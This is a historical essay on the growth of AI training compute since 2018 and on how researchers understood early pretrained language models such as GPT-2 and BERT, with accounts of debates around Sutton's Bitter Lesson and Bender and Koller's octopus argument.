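The fifteen systems recognised images or speech, translated, or played games, and none was a language model. The two most recent large ones, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, played board games. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 2018 would have expected enormous training runs, but would have had no reason to expect them to be on text.

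Better chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and companies being willing to pay for them. Large runs typically used one to eight GPUs between 2012 and 2014, and ten to a hundred over the next two years. Amodei and Hernandez thought this growth could continue for several more years. They pointed out that the hardware for the biggest runs still cost only a few million dollars, that companies used most of their AI computing to run finished networks and could divert some of it to training, and that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. They wrote only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". Brockman went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five more years with existing hardware technology.

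In 2019 OpenAI added about ten older systems to the study, going back to the perceptron of 1959, and found that training compute had doubled roughly every two years until 2012. The chart has nothing between the perceptron and the late 1980s, so that gap could easily include a long standstill. The trend may therefore be compatible with Moravec's account of thirty years in which AI researchers got no faster machines, although it seems to contradict it.

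### How long could anyone pay for it?

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote replies to the study. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) asked how long funding could sustain the trend. Compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computing fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest training run would therefore rise six- to ninefold a year.

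Carey started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the whole research budget of Amazon or Google. He assumed the US government could spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the share it had once spent on the Manhattan Project. By his calculation, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 or 6, though his formula contains a small error and the correct ranges are 3.5 to 4.2 years and 4.5 to 5.5. Even a new kind of chip that made computing a thousand times cheaper would add only three or four years. He concluded that the trend could last ten years at most, unless AI made the economy grow far faster.

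His starting figure was a rough guess. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had said the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. A threefold error in that figure would move the date by only about half a year.

This argument concerned when the trend must stop, and it left open how much AI could do by then. Carey noted that, on a middling estimate of the brain's computing power, within 3.5 years the trend would pass the compute needed to simulate eighteen years of human thought. He also offered a cruder test, which was to ask whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. By this test, anyone who thought the remaining gap was larger should expect AGI to be more than six years away.

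### Faster compute, weaker returns

In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (slightly revised in February 2019), Garfinkel thought that most people had drawn the wrong lesson. He reasoned that people already knew how good AI systems were, so if those systems had used far more compute than people realised, each unit of compute must have achieved less than they had assumed.

Suppose AI improved by 10 points on some scale between 2012 and 2017, entirely because of compute. Someone who believed that compute had followed Moore's law would attribute the gain to fewer than three doublings, worth about 4 points each. OpenAI's data show 18 doublings, which makes each worth about half a point. When budgets stop rising and compute goes back to doubling every two years, progress would drop from 2 points a year to about a quarter of a point.

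Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a level people would find disappointing, unless something major changed. He pointed out that people in other fields treat fast-growing inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry because they spend ever more on research and find new drugs no faster.

Garfinkel also set out how a more hopeful reader could argue the case: estimate the least compute that can match a human brain, argue that the trend would reach that level before the money ran out, and argue that this much compute would be nearly enough to train a system that does much of what people do. He doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. Even if someone did, he thought, OpenAI's data would only bring the date forward, perhaps from ten years to five, and would not strengthen the underlying argument about the brain.

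Whether this is right depends on how someone was forecasting before May 2018. Moravec and others who believed in a threshold had good reason to move their dates earlier, because the threshold had come closer. People who extrapolated from past progress in AI capabilities had reason to move theirs later, because they now knew that the pace depended on spending that could not keep growing. Brockman was using the trend to argue that AGI might be near, and Garfinkel was right that the data could not support this without an argument about the brain or what larger networks would learn.

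### The trend had already stopped

GPT-3 fell far below the trend. It came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero, long enough for nine doublings at the study's rate, or growth of more than 500-fold. But it used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. A training run on the trend line would have needed about a million petaflop/s-days. At GPT-3's price per unit of compute, that would have cost around $1.3 billion, more than Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

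Carey was right that the trend could not last, but it ended without anyone reaching his ceilings. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates that put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar at $12 million in 2019, and GPT-3 at $4.6 million. The estimates are rough, but the most famous projects seem to have become cheaper at a time when a company could have afforded a thousand times more. Carey had allowed for this and called his figures upper bounds.

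The slowdown also did not have the effect Garfinkel expected. GPT-3 impressed people far more than a single doubling of compute would suggest, because OpenAI used the compute to train on text. A chart that mixes Go programs, image networks and translation systems obscures this. DeepMind had already used half of GPT-3's compute on a board game by October 2017, so a lack of computing power does not explain why nobody trained a very large language model in 2018. The transformer was still new, and the few companies with enough hardware were not yet convinced that text was worth it.

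### Why later measurements came out slower

Sevilla and colleagues repeated the analysis with 123 systems instead of fifteen and found that compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. At that rate, compute grows about 1,700-fold in five years, compared with about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months.

When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, which suggests that Amodei and Hernandez had not miscounted. The 2018 study ended just after DeepMind had trained several exceptionally large Go programs, which made the trend steeper. Sevilla and colleagues preferred to put such projects in a separate group, which began in late 2015 when large companies started paying for flagship systems. Compute in this group doubled only about every ten months.

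The split is somewhat arbitrary. They first chose by eye which systems belonged to the large group, then found a statistical cut-off that gave the same answer, and wrote that they were not confident in the distinction. With sixteen systems in the group, the doubling time could be anywhere from about 8 to 17 months. They suggested several reasons for slower growth among the largest systems, including a global chip shortage, limited budgets, unpublished models, and the difficulty of spreading one network over many chips. The shortage began in 2020, so it cannot explain slower growth in the two years before GPT-3.

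Also in 2022, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculated what would happen if the original trend continued. The cost of one training run would exceed the GDP of the United States in June 2026. The trend was so steep that even large errors in their assumptions would hardly change the timing. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the date would move only to May 2027. By the end of 2025, one run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years, and if their count of chips was ten times too low, this would happen only a year later.

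They noticed that GPT-3 was already below the line and correctly concluded that growth was probably slowing. They also predicted that progress would depend far more on efficiency than on massive increases in compute, which was at best half right. They guessed that GPT-4 might be a hundred times the size of GPT-3 and need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days. According to Epoch AI, a research group that Sevilla helped to found, the largest known training run is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days, thirteen times their minimum for GPT-4.

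By chance, this is also almost exactly the brain milestone that Carey thought the trend could pass within 3.5 years. It took seven.

| What was growing | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fifteen results in OpenAI's study | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| The record, from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 | 2017–2020 | 32 months | 1.3-fold |
| Notable systems, measured again in 2022 | 2010–2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
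| The largest systems, measured again in 2022 | 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Leading language models | since 2020 | 5 months | 5-fold |

The last row is Epoch AI's estimate, which ranges from fourfold to sixfold. Someone who in 2018 expected compute to keep growing, but with about half as many doublings per year as the study reported, would have predicted the next eight years well.

Spending rose more slowly than Carey projected, but for longer. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Carey's limit on what a company could spend now looks too low. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That spending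 covers serving customers and running many experiments, however, while Carey's $20 billion was for one experiment.

The supply of chips may become the next limit. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, their share of that capacity rises by half every year. Growth in capacity has also slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Lohn and Musser described the same constraint but expected it sooner.

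### Was compute the right thing to measure?

Amodei and Hernandez named algorithms, data and compute as the three things that drive AI. They measured compute because it was the easiest to measure. They also thought the compute used to train a single model was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

For the period they studied, this was reasonable. Lohn and Musser noted that by 2018 researchers could match AlexNet with one twenty-fifth of the compute it needed in 2012. That is between four and five doublings in efficiency, while compute itself doubled eighteen times, so compute supplied about four-fifths of the combined growth. The comparison probably understates algorithmic progress, because it measures only how much less compute a new method needs for an old task. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which appeared in the same month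 as GPT-3, raised the saving to 44-fold and attributed more of AI's progress to new capabilities than to such savings.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to include recent models, which score close to 100 percent on old tests. They combined 38 tests into one scale, on which every model has a capability and every test a difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should get about half the answers right. They then assumed that

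capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way. This gave 0.168. For the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

If the compute in leading models also grew fivefold a year, algorithms contributed slightly more than half of the progress. But this estimate is very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues calculated k from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. One family alone gives a factor of 4, another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Algorithms contributed none of the progress if the factor is 1, and about 70 percent if it is 50.

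Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms is also a problem in itself. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method saves about 10 percent at 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. Most of the benefit from that algorithmic advance would depend on having the compute for the larger run. Ho and colleagues assumed that methods help equally at every size because they did not have enough data to test this.

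Jared Kaplan co-wrote the scaling laws of 2020 and is now chief science officer at Anthropic. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That is at most a fifth of Grok 4's total and about 300 times GPT-3's. Kaplan added that outsiders have typically overestimated the compute used to train Anthropic's models, so trend lines based on outside estimates may be too steep.

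His statement covers most of the models, but not all. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest ones could still have used more. Even so, the best model no longer reliably comes from the largest training run, though Amodei and Hernandez had assumed it would.

Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if companies use much of their compute to look for better methods. At GPT-3's price per operation, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $1.5 billion. Computing is much cheaper now, so a final training run of that size is a small part of what Anthropic spends in a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes how the rest helps: researchers think of ideas and use compute to test which ones work. He uses a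 model in which progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With these assumed exponents, ten times the compute makes the same researchers almost three times as productive.

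## How did researchers read the language models of 2018 and 2019?

None of the fifteen systems in OpenAI's compute study was a language model, but language research was changing quickly while Amodei and Hernandez were writing the study. Between January 2018 and February 2019, researchers published five models that first learned to predict text and then did well on other tasks.

| Model | Published | Learned to predict | Parameters | Training text |
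|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULMFiT | January 2018 | The next word | About 20 million | 103 million words of Wikipedia |
| ELMo | February 2018 | The next word and the previous word | About 94 million | About 800 million words of news |
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | The next token | 117 million | 7,000 unpublished books |
| BERT | October 2018 | Hidden tokens | 340 million | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia |
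| GPT-2 | February 2019 | The next token | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |

(The count for ULMFiT leaves out the numbers it stores for each word in its vocabulary.)

### Three ways to use a language model

Suppose a company wants to sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and has a few thousand that people have already labelled. The five models offered three ways to do this.

With ELMo, the company trains its own classifier and feeds it numbers taken from the language model. Classifiers of the time usually started from word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one list for each word. The word "bank" therefore had the same numbers in "river bank" as in "bank loan". Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, computed the numbers from the whole sentence instead. They ran a recurrent network over it in both directions and combined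 its layers:

ELMo vector = γ × (s₀ × input layer + s₁ × first layer + s₂ × second layer)

The classifier learns the weights s and the scale γ that suit its task, while the language model's parameters stay fixed. Adding these features to existing systems set records on six tasks. On questions about Wikipedia passages, for example, they raised one system's score from 81.1 to 85.8.

Peters and colleagues presented ELMo as a better way to represent words, and its language model only had to be good enough for that purpose. To save computation, they halved the dimensions of the best network from Jozefowicz and colleagues' 2016 study, accepting a perplexity of 39.7 instead of 30.0.

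The second way is fine-tuning. The company keeps the pretrained network, adds a small new output layer, and trains the whole network on its labelled reviews. Two Google researchers, Dai and Le, had tried this in 2015, but needed millions of documents from the same field to get good results. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, argued that the idea was sound but that people had not known how to train such models without making them forget what they had learned. Their method, ULMFiT, trains only the top layer at first, then adds the others one at a time, and changes the lower layers less than the upper ones.

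ULMFiT cut the error rate in classifying film reviews from 5.9 to 4.6 percent. With only 100 labelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled ones. Howard and Ruder had in mind practical tasks, such as detecting spam and sorting legal documents, and languages with little labelled data.

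OpenAI's GPT-1 applied fine-tuning to a transformer and to a wider range of tasks. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues reported the best results yet on 9 of 12 tasks. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a short story rose from 77.6 to 86.5 percent. They wanted a single model that would transfer to many tasks with little adaptation, because labelled data is scarce. Training took a month on eight GPUs and used 0.96 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 1/3,800 of what GPT-3 used.

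BERT then overtook GPT-1 within four months. In *BERT* (2018), Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google selected 15 percent of the tokens in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. BERT set records on eleven tasks. On questions about Wikipedia articles, a combination of BERT models scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people. Devlin and colleagues wanted one pretrained model to handle a broad set of language tasks, and fine-tuning it for any task in the paper took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines.

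The third way, which GPT-2 introduced on a large scale, is to do no further training. The user writes the input so that the answer is a likely continuation. To classify a review, the user can add "very" to the end and check whether the model assigns a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". OpenAI had already tried this with GPT-1 and got about 80 percent right, compared with 91.3 percent after fine-tuning. To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because internet users write that before a summary.

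### The comparison with vision

Most people in language research saw the new models as transfer learning, which uses what a model learned on one task to do better on another. They saw it as the same kind that computer vision researchers had used for years. Those researchers trained a network to sort the photographs in ImageNet, which taught it to detect features that are useful in almost any picture. They then fine-tuned it on a smaller collection for the job they cared about.

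Howard and Ruder explicitly called language modeling "a counterpart of ImageNet for NLP" (natural language processing). Devlin and colleagues also cited the fine-tuning of ImageNet models as an effective recipe. In the best-known statement of the comparison, *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, published in July 2018, Ruder (2018) wrote that pretrained language models might affect language research as widely as ImageNet models had affected vision. He expected that within a year people would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors, and BERT fulfilled that forecast months early. At the end of the year, Ruder described the ideas in his review *10 Exciting Ideas of 2018 in NLP* (2018) as mainly related to transfer learning and generalization.

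Ruder also understood why language models learn so much from predicting text. He wrote that the most accurate ones would need something like world knowledge or common sense. This is the main premise of the argument for scaling text prediction, but Ruder used it to explain why pretraining would help with other tasks.

The analogy with vision gave little reason to go further. ImageNet had made vision systems much better at recognising things, but nobody thought it had put them on course for general intelligence. The analogy also hid the fact that text needs no labels, whereas enlarging ImageNet meant paying people to label more photographs. Howard and Ruder noted that language modeling has almost unlimited data, and they expected better language models to give better results. But one of their suggestions for making pretraining more scalable was to predict only some words, such as the most frequent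 ones. That would save computation and probably do little harm to a classifier, but it would leave out many of the rare words that take the most knowledge to predict.

BERT supplied stronger evidence that size mattered. Devlin and colleagues trained six versions, and accuracy rose at every step from the smallest to the largest. They were most struck by a task with only 3,600 labelled examples, where accuracy rose from 79.8 percent with the smallest version to 87.8 percent with the largest. A larger network might easily have done worse on so few examples by memorising them. They described this as scaling to "extreme model sizes", though GPT-3 was about 500 times as large as their largest version.

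The same paper gave researchers good reason to doubt next-word prediction, the method that led to GPT-3. Devlin and colleagues trained a version of BERT that used only the words to the left, as GPT-1 does, keeping the data and number of layers the same. It scored 77.8 on the Wikipedia questions, while the version that used the words on both sides scored 87.9. A researcher who followed the evidence at the end of 2018 would probably have chosen BERT's method. BERT is badly suited to writing text or continuing a prompt, but this hardly mattered to anyone who planned to fine-tune it.

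### One task that contains the others

In the GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues proposed a different reading, pointing out that ordinary web pages contain demonstrations of many tasks. An article might quote a politician in French and then give the English translation. A model that predicts the English well has, in effect, translated the French.

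They also gave a more formal version. A system for one task learns

P(output given input)

and a system for many tasks must learn

P(output given input and task)

The task can be written as text, such as "translate to French". A labelled example is then a string containing the instruction, the English sentence and the French sentence. Ordinary supervised training scores a model only on the French sentence, while language modeling scores it on the whole string. A model that predicts the whole string as well as possible must therefore predict the French as well as possible. Mahoney had made a similar argument about questions and answers years earlier. Radford and colleagues wrote that the problem was whether anyone could train a model well enough in practice. They speculated that a large enough language model would start learning such tasks because doing so improves its predictions.

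OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, which left about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes. The model could still translate French into English, though badly.

OpenAI had already proposed this idea in June 2018, when the GPT-1 paper hypothesized that the model learns to perform many tasks in order to predict text better. The paper showed that scores on four tasks rose steadily during pretraining, before any fine-tuning. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-1 added that the model had been trained on one machine with a few thousand books, and that this suggested "significant room for improvement" with more compute and data.

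These documents are better evidence of what OpenAI's researchers thought in 2018 than Amodei's "halfway to everywhere" remark about GPT-1, which he made with hindsight in 2023. In early 2026 he told Patel that GPT-1 "didn't generalize well" because it was trained on only a narrow range of text, and that generalization began with GPT-2. He recalled giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, a crude form of linear regression. His two accounts give quite different impressions of how convincing GPT-1 was, but they may both be accurate, since the 2023 remark is about fine-tuning GPT-1 and the 2026 account is mostly about how well it predicted unfamiliar kinds of text.

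Even the GPT-2 paper did not forecast AGI. Radford and colleagues wanted to move from "narrow experts" to "competent generalists", but they described a path to better language processing systems. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), predicted that performance on language tasks would increase further with more compute and data. This correctly stated the claim about regular gains eleven months before the scaling laws were published. The announcement also predicted uses in writing assistants, better chatbots, translation and speech recognition.

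### Better with size, but still weak

GPT-2's results were mixed enough to support either reading. It set records on seven of eight tests of predicting text, without training on any of them, but did poorly on most other tasks.

| Task | GPT-2 without further training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63.2% | 59.2% for the previous best; over 95% for people |
| What an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% for the previous best; over 92% for people |
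| Questions in a conversation about a text | 55 | Almost 89 for a BERT system trained on the task |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summarizing news | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| Factual questions | 4.1% | 30–50% for systems that search documents |

GPT-2 lost most comparisons with the best system for each task, often by a wide margin. Those were the natural comparisons for someone who thought of pretraining as transfer learning. Someone who took the multitask argument seriously would instead compare GPT-2 with smaller versions of itself. The smallest answered under 1 percent of the factual questions, and the largest answered more than five times as many.

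Radford and colleagues also found that GPT-2 was still underfitting, meaning it had not yet learned all it could from its training text. It predicted new web pages about as well as those it had trained on, so it was not just memorising, and more training still lowered the loss.

Yet a sceptic could find signs of diminishing returns in the same results. On LAMBADA, the four sizes of GPT-2 scored 46.0, 55.5, 60.1 and 63.2 percent. Each doubling in size added about 6 points at first, then 4, then 3. GPT-3 later reached 76 percent without examples in its prompt, or just under 2 points more per doubling. The gains kept shrinking, but they continued as models grew by another factor of about a hundred.

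The researchers wrote that the model's performance without task-specific training was far from usable in practice, and undoubtedly no better than chance on many tasks. They were also unsure whether its size and training data could make up for the weakness of left-to-right prediction that BERT had exposed.

### What people thought GPT-2 was

Public attention went mainly to GPT-2's writing. OpenAI at first released only the smallest version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Its announcement included samples that read almost like human prose, though OpenAI had picked them by hand. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of the model's attempts were reasonable. The model also sometimes made basic errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

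The decision made GPT-2 famous as a text generator, and most of the argument was about whether such a generator was dangerous. VentureBeat tried the model and reported on its output and the records it had set. Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that OpenAI was acting as if its technology were different from what everyone else in language research was building. He had a point about the method, since OpenAI itself called GPT-2 a "direct scale-up" of GPT-1. But if the multitask argument was right, the most important thing about the result was that it had not required a new method.

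OpenAI released the second-smallest version of GPT-2 in May 2019, partly because it thought many other groups could already train something similar. It released the full model in November. After GPT-3 came out, Branwen wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-2 had surprised everyone, but that many people still expected diminishing or even negative returns from making it larger. The people who argued publicly in 2019 that GPT-2 pointed toward something bigger were mostly bloggers.

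### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the most developed objection to the multitask reading. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2020, after GPT-3, but they were responding to claims about models such as BERT, and they tested GPT-2.

In "Climbing towards NLU" (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between those forms and what speakers intend to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a language model trained only on forms has nothing from which to learn this relation, however much text it is trained on.

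They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it gets good at predicting how one person will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It can keep up small talk for a long time. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it cannot come up with anything useful.

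One reply, made by Piantadosi and Hill in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), is that much of meaning lies in how concepts relate to one another, and text is full of information about those relations. They argued that finding out whether a model has learned them requires looking inside it, and that its training data alone can't rule it out.

Li and colleagues tried something like this in 2022 with the board game Othello. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. So a network can learn about a hidden situation from form alone. But Othello moves determine the board, while text describes the world only partially and sometimes falsely, so the experiment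 is weaker evidence about language. It also does not show that the network knows what a board is.

Bender and Koller also proposed tests, but these poorly predicted what models would be able to do. GPT-2 gave useless answers to the message about the bear. Current chatbots answer it sensibly, though they have read a great deal about bears, while the octopus had read only two people's messages.

Another test was to train a model on Java code alone, without any examples of what the programs do, and then ask it for a program's output. In 2024 GPT-4 correctly predicted the output of 81 percent of a set of short Python functions when it could reason step by step. However, public code often includes tests that state the expected results, so GPT-4 did not meet the test's condition. In the third test, a model sees text and photographs but never learns which go together, and must then answer questions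 about a picture. Today's models can answer such questions, but they don't meet the condition either, because developers train them on pictures with matching text.

The clearest result in Bender and Koller's "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) came from an arithmetic test. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They argued that any model trained purely on text would fail too. The GPT-3 paper, published about six weeks before theirs, had already reported that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers without a mistake.

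## Who argued for scaling in public before GPT-3?

Five days after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published "GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence" (19 February 2019). A machine learning researcher had told him that GPT-2 was only a brute-force statistical pattern matcher, and Alexander replied that the same might be true of people. He was impressed that GPT-2 had picked up skills nobody had deliberately taught it, such as translating and summarizing. He did not think it was close to AGI, and he did not predict when, or at what size, a successor might be. But he took text prediction seriously as a route to AGI, an idea missing from the best-known argument for scale, which was published three weeks later.

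### The Bitter Lesson

On 13 March 2019, Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) that AI researchers had been repeating one mistake for 70 years. They build what they know about a problem into their programs, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then the program stops improving, and someone overtakes it with a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed, which is roughly true for the length of one project but not for much longer.

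He gave four examples:

| Field | What researchers built in | What won |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game | Massive search, which beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, so that the program could search less | Search combined with self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract | Statistical models from the 1970s on, then deep learning |
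| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Neural networks with very little built in |

Sutton named two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing power they get: search and learning. He did not mention GPT-2, which was then a month old, or any other language model, and his only sentence about language was about statistical methods taking over the field. Many people have still read the essay as support for GPT-3, since text prediction is a kind of learning. But his closing lines count against that reading. He wanted agents that can discover things as people do, "not which contain what we have discovered", and a network trained on web pages contains a great deal of what people have discovered.

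In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argued early and forcefully that computing power is decisive and that general methods suffice. The essay includes no measurements, so it says much less about how regular the gains would be, and it gives no date for AGI. Sutton attributed the pattern mainly to computing getting cheaper, but OpenAI's compute study had found that higher spending mattered more in the largest recent training runs.

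Sutton's chess example is also less clear-cut than he made it seem. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, later pointed out that Deep Blue relied on expert chess knowledge as well as search. Its designers had based many of its features on expert analysis of games its predecessors lost. Nielsen thought DeepMind's AlphaZero, which started from only the rules, fit Sutton's argument much better.

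### Objections from Brooks and Welling

The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. Image-recognition networks work well partly because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the network's structure, assemble the training set and decide on the labels. Katherine Bailey's *The Wrong Classroom* (2019), written four days later in response to the exchange, took this shift to be his central point.

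Brooks also thought that more should be built into networks. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but networks had not learned to do this from tens of millions of images. He believed this was why one network mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign.

His other objections were about the resources required. People can learn from a handful of examples what a network learns from billions. Training had become too expensive for individuals and even for large university departments, and some of it was beginning to have a significant carbon footprint. Chips were improving more slowly, and a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a brain. Brooks concluded that researchers should count all the resources a solution uses, including human work.

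He was right that the largest training runs would move out of reach of universities. But he called this "not a sustainable model" for further progress, and companies have sustained it for seven years. He also expected each new problem to need its own network design, and eventually its own chips. GPT-3 did many tasks with one network, and its design was nearly the same as GPT-2's. Even in vision, researchers showed in late 2020 that a transformer with much less built-in knowledge of images could match the specialized networks, though it needed an enormous number of pictures.

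Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied in April 2019 that Sutton had left out data. A model with few built-in assumptions needs many examples. In games, a program can generate unlimited examples by playing itself. But examples are scarce in medicine and in rare driving situations, and people have to fill the gaps with what they know.

This was probably the best objection to the essay as Sutton wrote it, since two of his four examples were games. Text turned out to be a large exception. Nobody can generate it by self-play, but people had already put trillions of words online, and a model can learn to predict them without labels.

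### Sutton's view of language models

Sutton wrote the most influential essay on scaling, but he did not foresee that text would be what scaled. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, published in September 2025, he said it was surprising how well neural networks handled language: "it wasn't expected. Language seemed different." This is a recollection, but it is more credible than most because it doesn't flatter him.

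He also doubts that language models are a good example of his lesson. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects them to run out of text and to lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another case of the same mistake.

Sutton's main argument is about goals and feedback. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns to predict what will happen when it acts. An animal can adjust when its prediction is wrong, but a language model in use can't, because its parameters no longer change. Sutton also thinks that without a goal, there is no right or wrong thing for the model to say.

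Patel replied that developers could start with a language model and then train it by reinforcement learning, which gives it goals. Models built this way had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case because the rules are known and a program can work out their consequences, while the physical world has to be learned by observation. He accepted that developers could in principle start with human knowledge, but said this had always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into that approach.

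This reply applies the bitter lesson to language models. It relies on the historical pattern, which Sutton told Patel need not hold for the next 70 years. So far, no system that learns only from its own experience has surpassed language models as a general assistant.

In 2026 he was slightly more generous. He told the investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that language models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they first made enormous scaling possible but the limits of human text will eventually hold them back. He now has a commercial interest in this view, since he and Javed founded a company to build agents that never stop learning. He also said he had given a talk on the bitter lesson a year before he published it, and that it came from decades of watching the field. GPT-2 is therefore unlikely to have prompted the essay.

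### What Branwen expected

Gwern Branwen spent much of 2019 working with GPT-2, including training it to write poetry, and reported on AI research in a regular newsletter. One rough way to compare models was to count how many poems Branwen had to read to find a good one. In a passage that the blogger nostalgebraist later quoted, Branwen put the number at a few hundred for the smallest GPT-2 and 50 to 100 for the largest. With GPT-3 it was about five.

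*The Scaling Hypothesis* grew out of the May 2020 newsletter, so it is a reaction to GPT-3. Soon afterwards, Branwen wrote in a forum comment that deep learning had been easy to predict for anyone who accepted the theory of Moravec, Sutskever and a few others, and pointed to the 2019 newsletter as well as the new one. But Branwen admits in the essay to not having fully accepted that theory. When first interested in AI, between 2004 and 2010, Branwen was highly skeptical of people who argued from computing power, and thought their forecasts seemed like numerology. The hypothesis had seemed more plausible every year since 2010.

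Even in early 2020, Branwen expected the gains from scaling to fade. Several companies had trained language models larger than GPT-2, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and their results seemed to show the gains starting to shrink. Branwen had read the scaling laws but still thought that by 100 billion parameters, further scaling might be hard to justify. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and showed no such slowdown. *The Scaling Hypothesis* is therefore good evidence of how a well-informed enthusiast saw the question that spring, and of how little weight even enthusiasts gave the published measurements.

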